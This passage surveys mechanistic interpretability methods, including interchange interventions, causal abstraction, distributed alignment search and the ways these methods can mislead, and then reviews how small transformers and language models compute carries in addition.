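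Geiger and colleagues explain the method with the addition task that their hand-built networks perform. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the donor input is 4, 5, 6. If a network starts by adding the first two numbers, replacing its stored sum with the donor's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This swap changes the output to 12 in one of their networks but leaves it at 6 in the network with the idle sum.

For 347 + 253, take 112 + 424 = 536 as the donor, which has no carry from the units. After the swap, the answer indicates what the replaced activations held:

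| Answer | What the replaced activations held |
|---|---|
| 590 | The carry into the tens, on which the later columns depend |
| 690 | A carry that affects only the tens digit |
| 630 | The donor's tens digit |
| 596 | The sum of the units digits |
| 536 | Everything about the donor that determines the answer |
| 600 | Nothing that the answer depends on |

Replacing all the activations at one position often makes the network give the donor's whole answer. This helps locate the information, but it isn't evidence about carries in particular.

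The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output is the one the procedure predicts:

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, L ← s) = A(b, V ← s)

Here *b* is the base input and *s* is the donor input. N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on *b* when the activations at location *L* come from its run on *s*. A(b, V ← s) is the procedure's output on *b* when the variable *V* takes its value on *s*.

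This score also needs a baseline. Two random sums have the same units carry 50.5% of the time, and in those cases the procedure predicts that the swap won't change the output. Replacing activations that have no effect on the output would therefore score 50.5%. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues focus especially on pairs in which the swap should change the output.

Geiger and colleagues' main experiment used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences came from templates with words such as "every", "some" and "not", and the natural procedure compares them phrase by phrase. The researchers tried a million swaps among 1,000 examples, looking for the relation between the objects of the two sentences. Probes could decode this relation at almost every location tested, but swapping worked at only a few. The best was in the fourth layer, at the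 adjective in the first sentence's object. The predictions held only on a subset of the examples, so the evidence that BERT uses the relation is limited to that subset.

### When a procedure describes a network

If the swaps always work, for every variable and every pair of inputs, the procedure is what researchers call a causal abstraction of the network. The definition needs an alignment map, which assigns each variable to a part of the activations, along with a function τ that translates activations into values of the variables. The procedure *A* is an abstraction of the network *N* if, for every input *x* and every intervention that sets activations *I* to values *i*,

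τ(N with I set to i, run on x) = A with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x)

Changing the network's activations and then decoding the result must give the same answer as decoding the activations first and then making the corresponding change in the procedure. For 347 + 253, changing the ones-column carry from 1 to 0 changes the procedure's answer from 600 to 590, so swapping the corresponding activations must make the network answer 590 too.

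Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have a complete causal account of any network, since they know all its weights, but that people can't follow this account. They define when a simpler account is faithful to the full one, and treat patching, removal and steering as different ways of testing that faithfulness. Trained networks rarely match a procedure perfectly, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how close they come.

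A match also depends on the direction of the swap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two tests. Copying activations from a correct run into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the correct run tests whether the ones they replace are necessary. Suppose a neuron activates only when both "Nobel" and "Peace" are in the prompt, and the answer depends on that neuron. Corrupting either word or the neuron makes the answer wrong, so all three are necessary. If both words are corrupted, restoring one doesn't bring back the answer, but restoring the neuron does, so only the neuron is sufficient by itself.

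A swap that changes the output doesn't show that the network has no other route to the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls the replaced activations a sufficient handle on the behaviour, since changing other parts of the network may work equally well. This matters less for the question of whether a network adds in steps, because a swap that reliably produces 590 links a particular value to a particular wrong answer. That is more direct evidence about the procedure than showing that the network fails when some activations are missing.

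### Learning which directions to swap

Interchange interventions need a location, and the variable may not sit in any convenient group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for inputs that are 0 or 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

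- u₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- u₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is true if u₁ + u₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for *p* = *q* = 1. With *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = *q* = 1 as the donor, replacing the base's *p* with the donor's should make the output true. If u₁ held *p*, swapping in the donor's u₁ would have the same effect. But the donor's u₁ is 0.60 and the base's u₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the output stays false.

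The network represents *p* and *q* along separate directions, rotated by 20 degrees from the two units. The weighted sum 0.94u₁ + 0.34u₂ equals *p*. Swapping only this quantity changes the base's activations to (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, and the output becomes true. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would have wrongly concluded that the network has no variable for *p*.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap compactly as

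h′ = πhₛ + (I − π)h_b, with π = AᵀA

where h_b and hₛ are the activations of the base and the donor, *I* is the identity matrix, and the rows of *A* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The matrix π keeps the part of a vector that lies along those directions. The edited activations therefore have the donor's values along them and the base's values everywhere else. The search starts with arbitrary directions and adjusts them over many pairs of inputs until the network's outputs match the procedure's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many directions to swap, while a version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that as well.

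Unlike a probe, an alignment search is trained to control the network's output. This makes it better evidence of use, but it can also succeed because of accidental features of the network. Its accuracy can be above chance even on a random network, if the network has far more hidden neurons than inputs.

Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. The natural procedure is to work out whether each pair is equal and then compare the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, the search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 for this procedure in the first layer, on the pairs it had trained on. A direct search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. A rival procedure, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and does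 all the comparing in the last step, scored about 0.5, the same as chance.

They then checked whether the directions for "the first pair is equal" were a combination of separate directions for the individual objects. The score was again about 0.5, so the network seems to have computed the equality and stored the result.

A language model gave a different result. It was a version of BERT trained on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the answer depends on whether one word implies the other. Swapping a learned set of directions for that relation gave an accuracy of 1.00. But this set could be split almost perfectly into directions for the individual words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT was storing the two words side by side and computing the relation between them later.

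The same thing could happen with a carry. Suppose a network keeps one copy of the units digits for writing the units digit of the answer and another for working out the tens. Replacing the second copy, 7 and 3, with 2 and 4 would also turn 600 into 590. The swapped location would then hold only the digits, and a later layer would work out the carry from them. Checking whether the swapped directions separate into digits would reveal this.

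Muratore and Mathis identify another limit of the score. It compares only outputs, so two procedures that give the same output after every swap score the same, even if they reach it differently. Because the score doesn't depend on the full procedure, they have the researcher specify only the possible answers and a rule for choosing among them. For a carry, the possible answers are the sum with it and the sum without it. The directions they learned this way could also produce a requested answer without a donor in 94.8% of new cases.

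### Rival algorithms in a language model

Dai and colleagues applied several of these interventions to Qwen-3-1.7B, the language model in which a simple rule based on the latest symbol was easy to decode even where it didn't affect the output. The sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and update it after every symbol.

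They compared this belief with the corresponding quantities in three other methods: the latest-symbol rule, a weighted combination of the last four symbols, and a method that estimates the process from counts of single symbols, pairs and triples. In each case, the probe reduced the activations to the eight directions in which they varied most and fitted a linear map *M* from these to the quantity *r*.

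Their three interventions become more and more specific:

- The first replaces the whole activation vector at the latest position with the donor's.
- The second replaces only the eight directions. This is the swap formula above, with the directions chosen by how much the activations vary along them.
- The third makes the smallest change that brings the probe's reading to the donor's value. If *U* holds the eight directions and M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *M*, which reverses the map as far as possible, the change is

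Δ = UM⁺(r_donor − r̂_base)

The third test steers a reading to a chosen value when the variable has more than two possible values. Dai and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of sequences whose most probable values differed, so an intervention with no effect couldn't score well by leaving the value unchanged.

All three interventions on the ideal predictor's belief moved the model's predictions towards the donor's, both in the setting where the latest symbol is nearly sufficient and in the noisy one, where it isn't. In the noisy setting, the belief was decodable in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector there had no effect, probably because later layers could still attend to the earlier symbols of the base sequence and recompute the belief from them. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was decodable but replacing the whole vector failed throughout. That model was also worse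 at the task.

The interventions were less successful at choosing between the methods. When the latest symbol was nearly sufficient for prediction, interventions for all the methods had strong effects, as expected if their predictions hardly differ. In the noisy setting, intervening on the weighted combination of four symbols had a clearly stronger effect than intervening on the latest-symbol rule or the count-based method. The weighted combination also came closest to the model's predictions, matching them from about the 64th symbol. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model approximates the ideal predictor using a short window of recent symbols.

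The evidence against the latest-symbol rule is stronger than the evidence for the four-symbol rule, because Dai and colleagues tested the four-symbol rule by changing its scores for the next symbol, which are almost the output itself. Late in the network, any direction that represents those scores will probably steer the answer, whichever method produced them. The rule's real intermediate variable is the set of weights it learns from the sequence so far. Dai and colleagues could decode these weights, with the smallest errors in the early and late layers. A test closer to the 590 example would swap the weights between two sequences, keep the last four symbols the same, and check whether the prediction becomes the one that the new weights give for the old symbols.

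## How an intervention can mislead

If a researcher sets the units carry in 347 + 253 to 0 and the network answers 590, that is much better evidence of step-by-step computation than a high probe score. But the strength of this evidence depends on how the researcher chose which activations to change. A search that adjusts this choice until the output matches a prediction may succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. An intervention can also fail because the researcher changed the wrong activations.

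### Alignment maps that fit any procedure

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable along a set of directions, so its alignment map is a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction allows the map to be any invertible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers for the donor's and converts the result back into activations.

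Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any such map is allowed, every procedure for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
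- The network has enough room for the procedure's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable in practice, although the third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies.

An intervention can succeed on a variable that the network never computes. Suppose a network looks up whole sums in a table and never computes a carry. We could number every sum and build a map that converts the activations for 347 + 253 into that sum's number and its units carry, 1. Changing the carry to 0 gives a combination that never occurs in a normal run, so the map can convert it back into any activations, including some that make the network answer 590. The same method works for every other sum. Every change to the carry then produces the answer column addition would give, but only because the map contains those answers. The objection that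 a probe may compute the variable itself therefore applies to interventions too.

Sutter and colleagues show that real maps can learn to do something similar. They reused the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. When the maps were rotations, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are harder to reach there. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

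A second test used Pythia, a family of language models. In a story where Kristi and Juana find a mango and "Kristi gave it to", the model should name Juana. The procedure's variable is the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned this task, but nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only started to do the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely, but was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may also perform part of the task itself.

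The maps failed when the test stories used names missing from the maps' training data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search can learn one that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to do that.

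### The case for restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements a procedure even if the map is very complicated, because the map still lets a researcher completely control the network in the procedure's terms. But they argue that such an implementation may explain very little.

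They illustrate this with a circuit for the same task of comparing two pairs. One unit, *f*, holds 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise. Another unit, *a*, computes the answer from all four objects at once, and the output copies *a*. Nothing takes *f* as input, so it has no effect on the output, like the unused sum in the three-unit network that adds *i*, *j* and *k*.

A map can still make this circuit look as if it works in steps. Let *s* be 1 if *f* and *a* are equal and 0 otherwise, so that *s* is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so *f* = 1, *a* = 0 and *s* = 0. To set *f* to 0 while keeping *s* at 0, the map has to change *a* to 1. The output then switches to "alike", as it should if neither pair matches, but it does so because the map changed the answer directly.

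Changing *f* from 0 to 1 has to raise *a* when the second pair matches and lower it when it doesn't. A linear map can't do this, because a linear swap makes the same change to *a* whenever the base and donor differ in the same way. In this case, restricting the maps to linear ones leads to the right conclusion.

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer some maps to others because they think explanations should help predict what a network will do on new inputs and after further training. For example, a network that really stores "these two are the same" should be able to compare arrows as soon as it can tell up from down. There is no reason to expect this if the variable exists only under a contrived map. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle unusual versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

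Restricting the map to linear ones can miss variables, because some networks store them nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol along the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, and encode its position in the vector's size. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but they don't expect one kind of map to be right for every system.

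### Waking a silent pathway

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

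With 1 as the base input and 5 as the donor, swapping h₁ alone leaves the output unchanged because h₁ is disconnected, and so does swapping h₂ alone because h₂ is 0 in both runs. Swapping along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes does change the output. The donor has a higher value along this direction because its h₁ is higher, and the swap divides the difference of 4 equally between the two units. That gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer. The information came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the silent one, although the network never uses either.

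Something similar can happen in an MLP layer of the language model GPT-2 small. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and that end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They searched for directions that encode the order of the names and swapped the activations along them between sentences with different orders. They also repeated the swap after removing the part of each direction that has no effect on the rest of the network.

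| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

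The lead is the difference between the two names' scores, and a reduction of more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead on average. One direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that normal activations usually vary along disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. The h₃ direction in the copying network is clearly the right one. When they removed its disconnected part and swapped what was left, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so even h₃ would be an illusion by this test.

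That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, which weakens the swap. Makelov and colleagues ran the test with the direction at length 1, which makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes the test, because removing the disconnected part leaves both directions pointing the same way. The copying network is too small for this test to tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions.

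The other dispute is about the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues treat it as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. They add that the right name's lead over the other name can halve without changing the answer, for example if its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that halves the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both sides agree that GPT-2 doesn't store the order of the names in the MLP layer. A researcher who required a high interchange intervention accuracy would not have been misled here.

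Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions in factual recall, using directions fitted to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model give the donor's answer, which it can do without encoding any interesting variable. They recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on different ones.

### Activations outside their normal range

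The misleading swap in the copying network sets h₂ to 2, a value it never takes in normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

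In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can tell these cases apart. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After an intervention succeeded, they switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance from edited activations to the nearest normal ones did not reliably reveal misleading interventions. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a success that depended on a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and at most 0.62 on any task.

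A test further downstream did better. It repeats the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The test scored at least 0.82 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

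Alignment searches often found the planted pathways. On the he-or-she task, when these pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes of a search trained on the altered models depended mostly on the pathways. This doesn't show that the problem is common in ordinary networks. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on out-of-range neurons. In unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search on subject–verb agreement, but Liu and Chen had prevented that search from using the directions most likely to hold the real variable. Their check would also miss pathways that keep every neuron in range.

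### Joining two unrelated directions

A swap can mislead even without a silent pathway like the one in the copying network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but connects to nothing later in the model. The model routinely uses a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb from singular to plural. The model would then appear to use gender to choose the verb's number.

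Researchers found "parasite features" in trained models on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also report that some models have directions that add a constant to a sum.

This is a serious problem for the carry test. Removing the units carry always lowers the answer by 10, as from 600 to 590, and adding one raises it by 10, as from 599 to 609. Moving the activations along a direction that shifts every answer by 10 would give the same results. The activations probably also have a direction that separates sums with a units carry from sums without one, since a weighted sum of the digits is enough for that. If a map combines the two directions, every swap could succeed in a network that never uses the carry.

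One check is to compare activations along the direction of the shift in normal runs. If sums with and without a units carry have the same values along it, the network isn't using that direction to pass on the carry. Another check is to change activations only along the direction that separates the two kinds of sum. If the answer stays at 600, the later layers aren't using that direction.

### When the best decoder has no effect

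Steering along a probe's own direction avoids the risks of a learned map, but it can fail even if the network uses the variable. Emneby and colleagues compared a least-squares probe for birth years with a penalised one in Llama-2-7B, and steering along the least-squares probe's direction failed. Their theory explains why the probe that decodes best can be worse for steering.

Consider a direction that has no real relationship to the target. In a sample of *n* examples, it will still have a small covariance with the target by chance, typically about σᵥσ_f / √n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along that direction and of the target. Least squares divides the covariance by σᵥ², so the typical weight is

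|w| ≈ σ_f / (σᵥ√n)

With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, a direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. The probe therefore puts most of its weight on directions in which the activations barely vary. In Llama, the least-squares direction was 84.7° from the one found by alignment search, which is nearly perpendicular. The penalised probe's direction was 26.3° from it.

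A probe fitted without sampling noise can still steer a network badly. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. They probed for the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to these states, using every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. The least-squares probe's error was about 40 times smaller than the penalised probe's, but steering with it gave errors about 110 times larger. A single direction along which the activations hardly vary held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight.

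Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and choosing the one whose probe controls the output best. This makes the probe a better tool but a less independent test, because they used the intervention results to choose it. They measured the final effect on the same data they had used to choose the penalty, so a stricter test would use new examples. The theory covers only probes for quantities, not the yes-or-no probes that researchers would use for carries.

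### A failed tool and an easy success

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) encountered both problems in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a study of chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers have decoded final answers from activations partway through this text and concluded that the model had already decided. Han and colleagues suspected that a probe may instead detect the answer option the model is about to mention.

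In one study, researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several answer options and probed the activations just before the model first named a wrong one. One probe identified the option about to be mentioned 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A second probe, for the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. To check whether the second probe could detect an answer, they added a signal for the correct option to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe could detect that kind of signal, though it might still miss an answer stored differently.

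The result reversed in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, where probes could decode both the next option and the final answer, but decoded the final answer much better. The model, task and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause is unclear.

Han and colleagues then tested whether the decoded option affects what the model does. They steered the activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another option. They had decided beforehand to check that steering at the point where the model writes its answer would change that answer. It changed the answer in 0 of 400 cases. The steering code was running, because steering elsewhere changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Since the check had failed, they drew no conclusion from the experiment. Without the check, they could have reported the failed steering as evidence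 that the model doesn't use the variable.

Next, they replaced the whole activation vector before one option's name with the vector from just before another option's name in the same text.

| Replacement | Model names the donor's option | Model names the original option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Vector from before the other option | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| Vector from a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
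| Noise of the same size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap clearly works, and the noise result shows that the size of the change doesn't explain why. But Han and colleagues call the success close to expected. The activations just before a name have to contain whatever the later layers need to write that name, so replacing all of them should usually change it. The experiment doesn't isolate a variable, let alone a decision. Although the swaps controlled the next word, they changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

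### Controls to look for

Suppose a paper reports that swapping activations along a learned direction changes a network's answers as if the units carry had changed. The minimum comparison is an equally large change along a random direction. A learned direction can easily beat this, because the search tried many directions and the random one is a single guess. A fairer comparison runs the same search on a false target, such as a carry assigned at random to each pair of units digits. If the search also succeeds on that target, its success on the real carry is little evidence that the network computes it.

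The paper should also report the results of running the search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same kind of map and number of examples. Any accuracy on the untrained copy comes from the map or from accidental features of the network. The difference between the two accuracies is more informative than the trained network's accuracy alone.

As with probes, the paper should test the swaps on pairs of units digits that are missing from the training data. This test would expose a map that has memorised the right result for each pair, just as it exposed the maps that had memorised names. It wouldn't rule out a parasite feature, because a weighted sum of digits also works on new pairs.

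Finally, the paper should report what else the intervention changed. If an intervention changes the carry in 347 + 253, the units digit should still be 0, so an answer of 593 is a failure even though its tens digit is right. The paper should also report the share of answers that match neither the original nor the prediction. In Han and colleagues' experiment, vectors from random positions rarely made the model name the donor's option, but almost half the time they stopped it from naming the original one.

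## Carry bits and partial sums in arithmetic

Small transformers trained only on addition have passed stricter tests for carries than any language model has. The best-tested ones do not add in the order taught in school.

### Adding from left to right

In school, people learn to add the units first, but a transformer that writes its answer in the usual order has to produce the leading digit first. It also receives the digits of each number in that order. In 347 + 253, the network can add the tens column (4 + 5 = 9) when it reaches the 5 of 253, but the 3 that determines whether a carry arrives comes one position later.

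In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums. For each middle digit of the answer, one attention head reads the digit's own column and two others read the two columns to its right. The network adds 45 + 55 correctly, where the units carry passes through one column that adds up to 9. It does badly on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two such columns. They suggest that such a small network lacks the capacity to pass a carry further, and that training favours the more common cases.

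Larger networks solve this. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a later paper by Quirke, Neo and Barez, describes an algorithm that gives each column one of three statuses:

- 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, so that it produces no carry whatever arrives
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so that it always produces one
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9

The units column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. To combine a column's status *X* with the status *Y* of whatever lies to its right, the algorithm uses the rule

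combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, otherwise X

For 347 + 253:

| Column | Sum of digits | Status | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | U | combine(U, 1) = 1 |
| Units | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The hundreds digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6. The algorithm can set the tens column to U before the units arrive and replace the U with a 1 afterwards. How the columns are grouped doesn't matter, because the result is always the first status from the left that isn't U. The columns can therefore be merged in groups, like the reshuffles in Li, Guo and Andreas's networks, and a long chain of carries doesn't need one layer per column.

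Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so the researchers made these hard cases much more common in the training data. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems, and 27 of those could add. An automated search found every step of the algorithm in all 27, in an order the algorithm allows, though different networks used different heads for the same step. In heads that compute a column's status, the activations form three clusters along their directions of greatest variation, one per status. These clusters are better evidence than a probe score, because nobody trained a classifier to find them. The school method also does not use the status U.

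The researchers then tested whether these parts are enough. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 parts (each part is one head or MLP at one position) and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy. With 48 random parts instead, it kept none. In a harsher test, they kept the original 48 parts but replaced the other outputs with values from different problems, and the network kept 62% of its accuracy.

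Four of the networks underwent more detailed interventions. Swapping in activations that differed only in the carry that determines an answer digit changed only that digit, while swapping activations between problems with the same carry did not change it. Gradually shifting the carry signal from one value to the other made the digit switch abruptly, as expected for a yes-or-no variable.

These swaps mostly test the last step, where the carry joins the column's sum. If the hundreds digit of 347 + 253 loses its carry there, the answer should become 500, because the tens digit receives its own carry separately. Setting the units carry to 0 should give 590. An ablation in a five-digit network comes closer to testing that earlier step. Removing a single head at the last digit of the question damaged the four highest digits of the answer and spared the lowest two. That fits the algorithm, because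 the head helps compute the carry out of the tens. Quirke, Neo and Barez do not claim to have found a head that identifies which column decides a carry, so the middle of the chain is still the least certain part.

Their work on subtraction shows that ablation can miss a variable that matters. In a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts, several heads in the last layer deliver the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. Replacing the whole group's activations with those from a problem with the opposite borrow changed the digit every time, but replacing any one head's activations had almost no effect. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them used the borrow. The automated search missed about ten such parts.

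### Column sums in one layer, carries in the next

The left-to-right order comes from how these networks read and write. Kruthoff mainly studied transformers that receive a whole three-digit addition problem at once and output all three answer digits together. The two-layer versions divide the work much as the school method does.

In the first layer, attention brings together the two digits of each column, and the MLP groups the columns by whether they add up to 10 or more, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, attention passes this information to the column on the left, and the final MLP adds the 1. When Kruthoff removed the final MLP, the averages over six networks were:

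| Type of sum | Example | Hundreds digit correct | Tens digit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 | 90% | 95% |
| Carry from the units only | 128 + 345 | 89% | 10% |
| Carry from the tens only | 182 + 345 | 14% | 99% |
| Carry from both | 157 + 268 | 14% | 1% |
| Carry from the units through a 9 | 347 + 253 | 12% | 0% |

Nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too low. An ablation normally gives the researcher no particular answer to look for, but here it does. A network that has lost only the ability to add the 1 should write every column's sum without its carry. For 157 + 268 it should therefore write 315, and it usually did. (Removing only the units carry would give 415, because the tens digits alone add up to 11.)

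Removing one head of the second layer instead often made the networks add a carry to digits that didn't need one, though they still added carries where they were needed. In sums with no carries, the tens digit was one too high 69% of the time. This head evidently helps to determine where a carry belongs, and the final MLP adds it. Because the two ablations cause different and predictable errors, they are good evidence that determining where a carry belongs and adding it are separate steps.

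The networks have no general method for adding numbers of any length, though. After training on three-digit sums, they got 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought them close to perfect, and the one network Kruthoff examined after this training divided the work in the same way. The parts for carrying were therefore probably reusable, but the networks needed a few examples before they applied them to more columns.

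Kruthoff looked for the same pattern in three language models with 7 billion parameters. In Llemma, a model for mathematics, removing two heads whose attention links the digits of each column reduced accuracy on four-digit sums from 87% to 30%. Its activations separated sums by whether a column reached 10 and, in some later layers, by whether a digit needed a carry. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, but it is not conclusive. The ablation shows that the model needs those two heads to add, which would be true of many methods, and no experiment changed a carry in the activations to see whether the answer changed.

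### Carries in the layers of a language model

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used linear probes and the logit lens to trace addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The logit lens converts the activations after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The structure of the formula became decodable first, while the right answer still ranked far down among the candidate tokens. Features of the computation, including the carries, became decodable next, followed by the individual digits of the sum. Near the output, the right token ranked first.

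Yan takes this sequence as a sign of internal computation rather than memorisation. The individual digits of the answer are the most useful evidence, since a linear probe can't calculate them from separately stored inputs. The carries are less useful because a linear probe can calculate them that way, and Yan's study didn't show that the model uses them.

A language model could also get most carries right without following them through every column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models have difficulty adding several numbers because they take account of too few columns to the right of the digit they are writing.

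If a model works out a carry from only the next column to the right, more carries are ambiguous as more numbers are added. With two numbers, that column settles the carry unless its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. With three numbers, the carry coming into that column can be 0, 1 or 2, so the carry out of it is ambiguous whenever the digits' sum ends in 8 or 9, which happens two times in ten. Each further number adds another tenth. With three random numbers, guessing the likelier option in the ambiguous cases is right five times in six, so errors would be uncommon and would fall on a recognisable set of sums.

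### A carry that varies continuously

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied such errors in Qwen3-4B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. For every digit of the answer, they defined a quantity they call the carry potential. If rₖ is the sum of the digits in column *k*, counting from the units as column 0, the potential for that column is

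Φₖ = rₖ₋₁/10 + rₖ₋₂/100 + rₖ₋₃/1000 + …

The carry into the column is the potential Φₖ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

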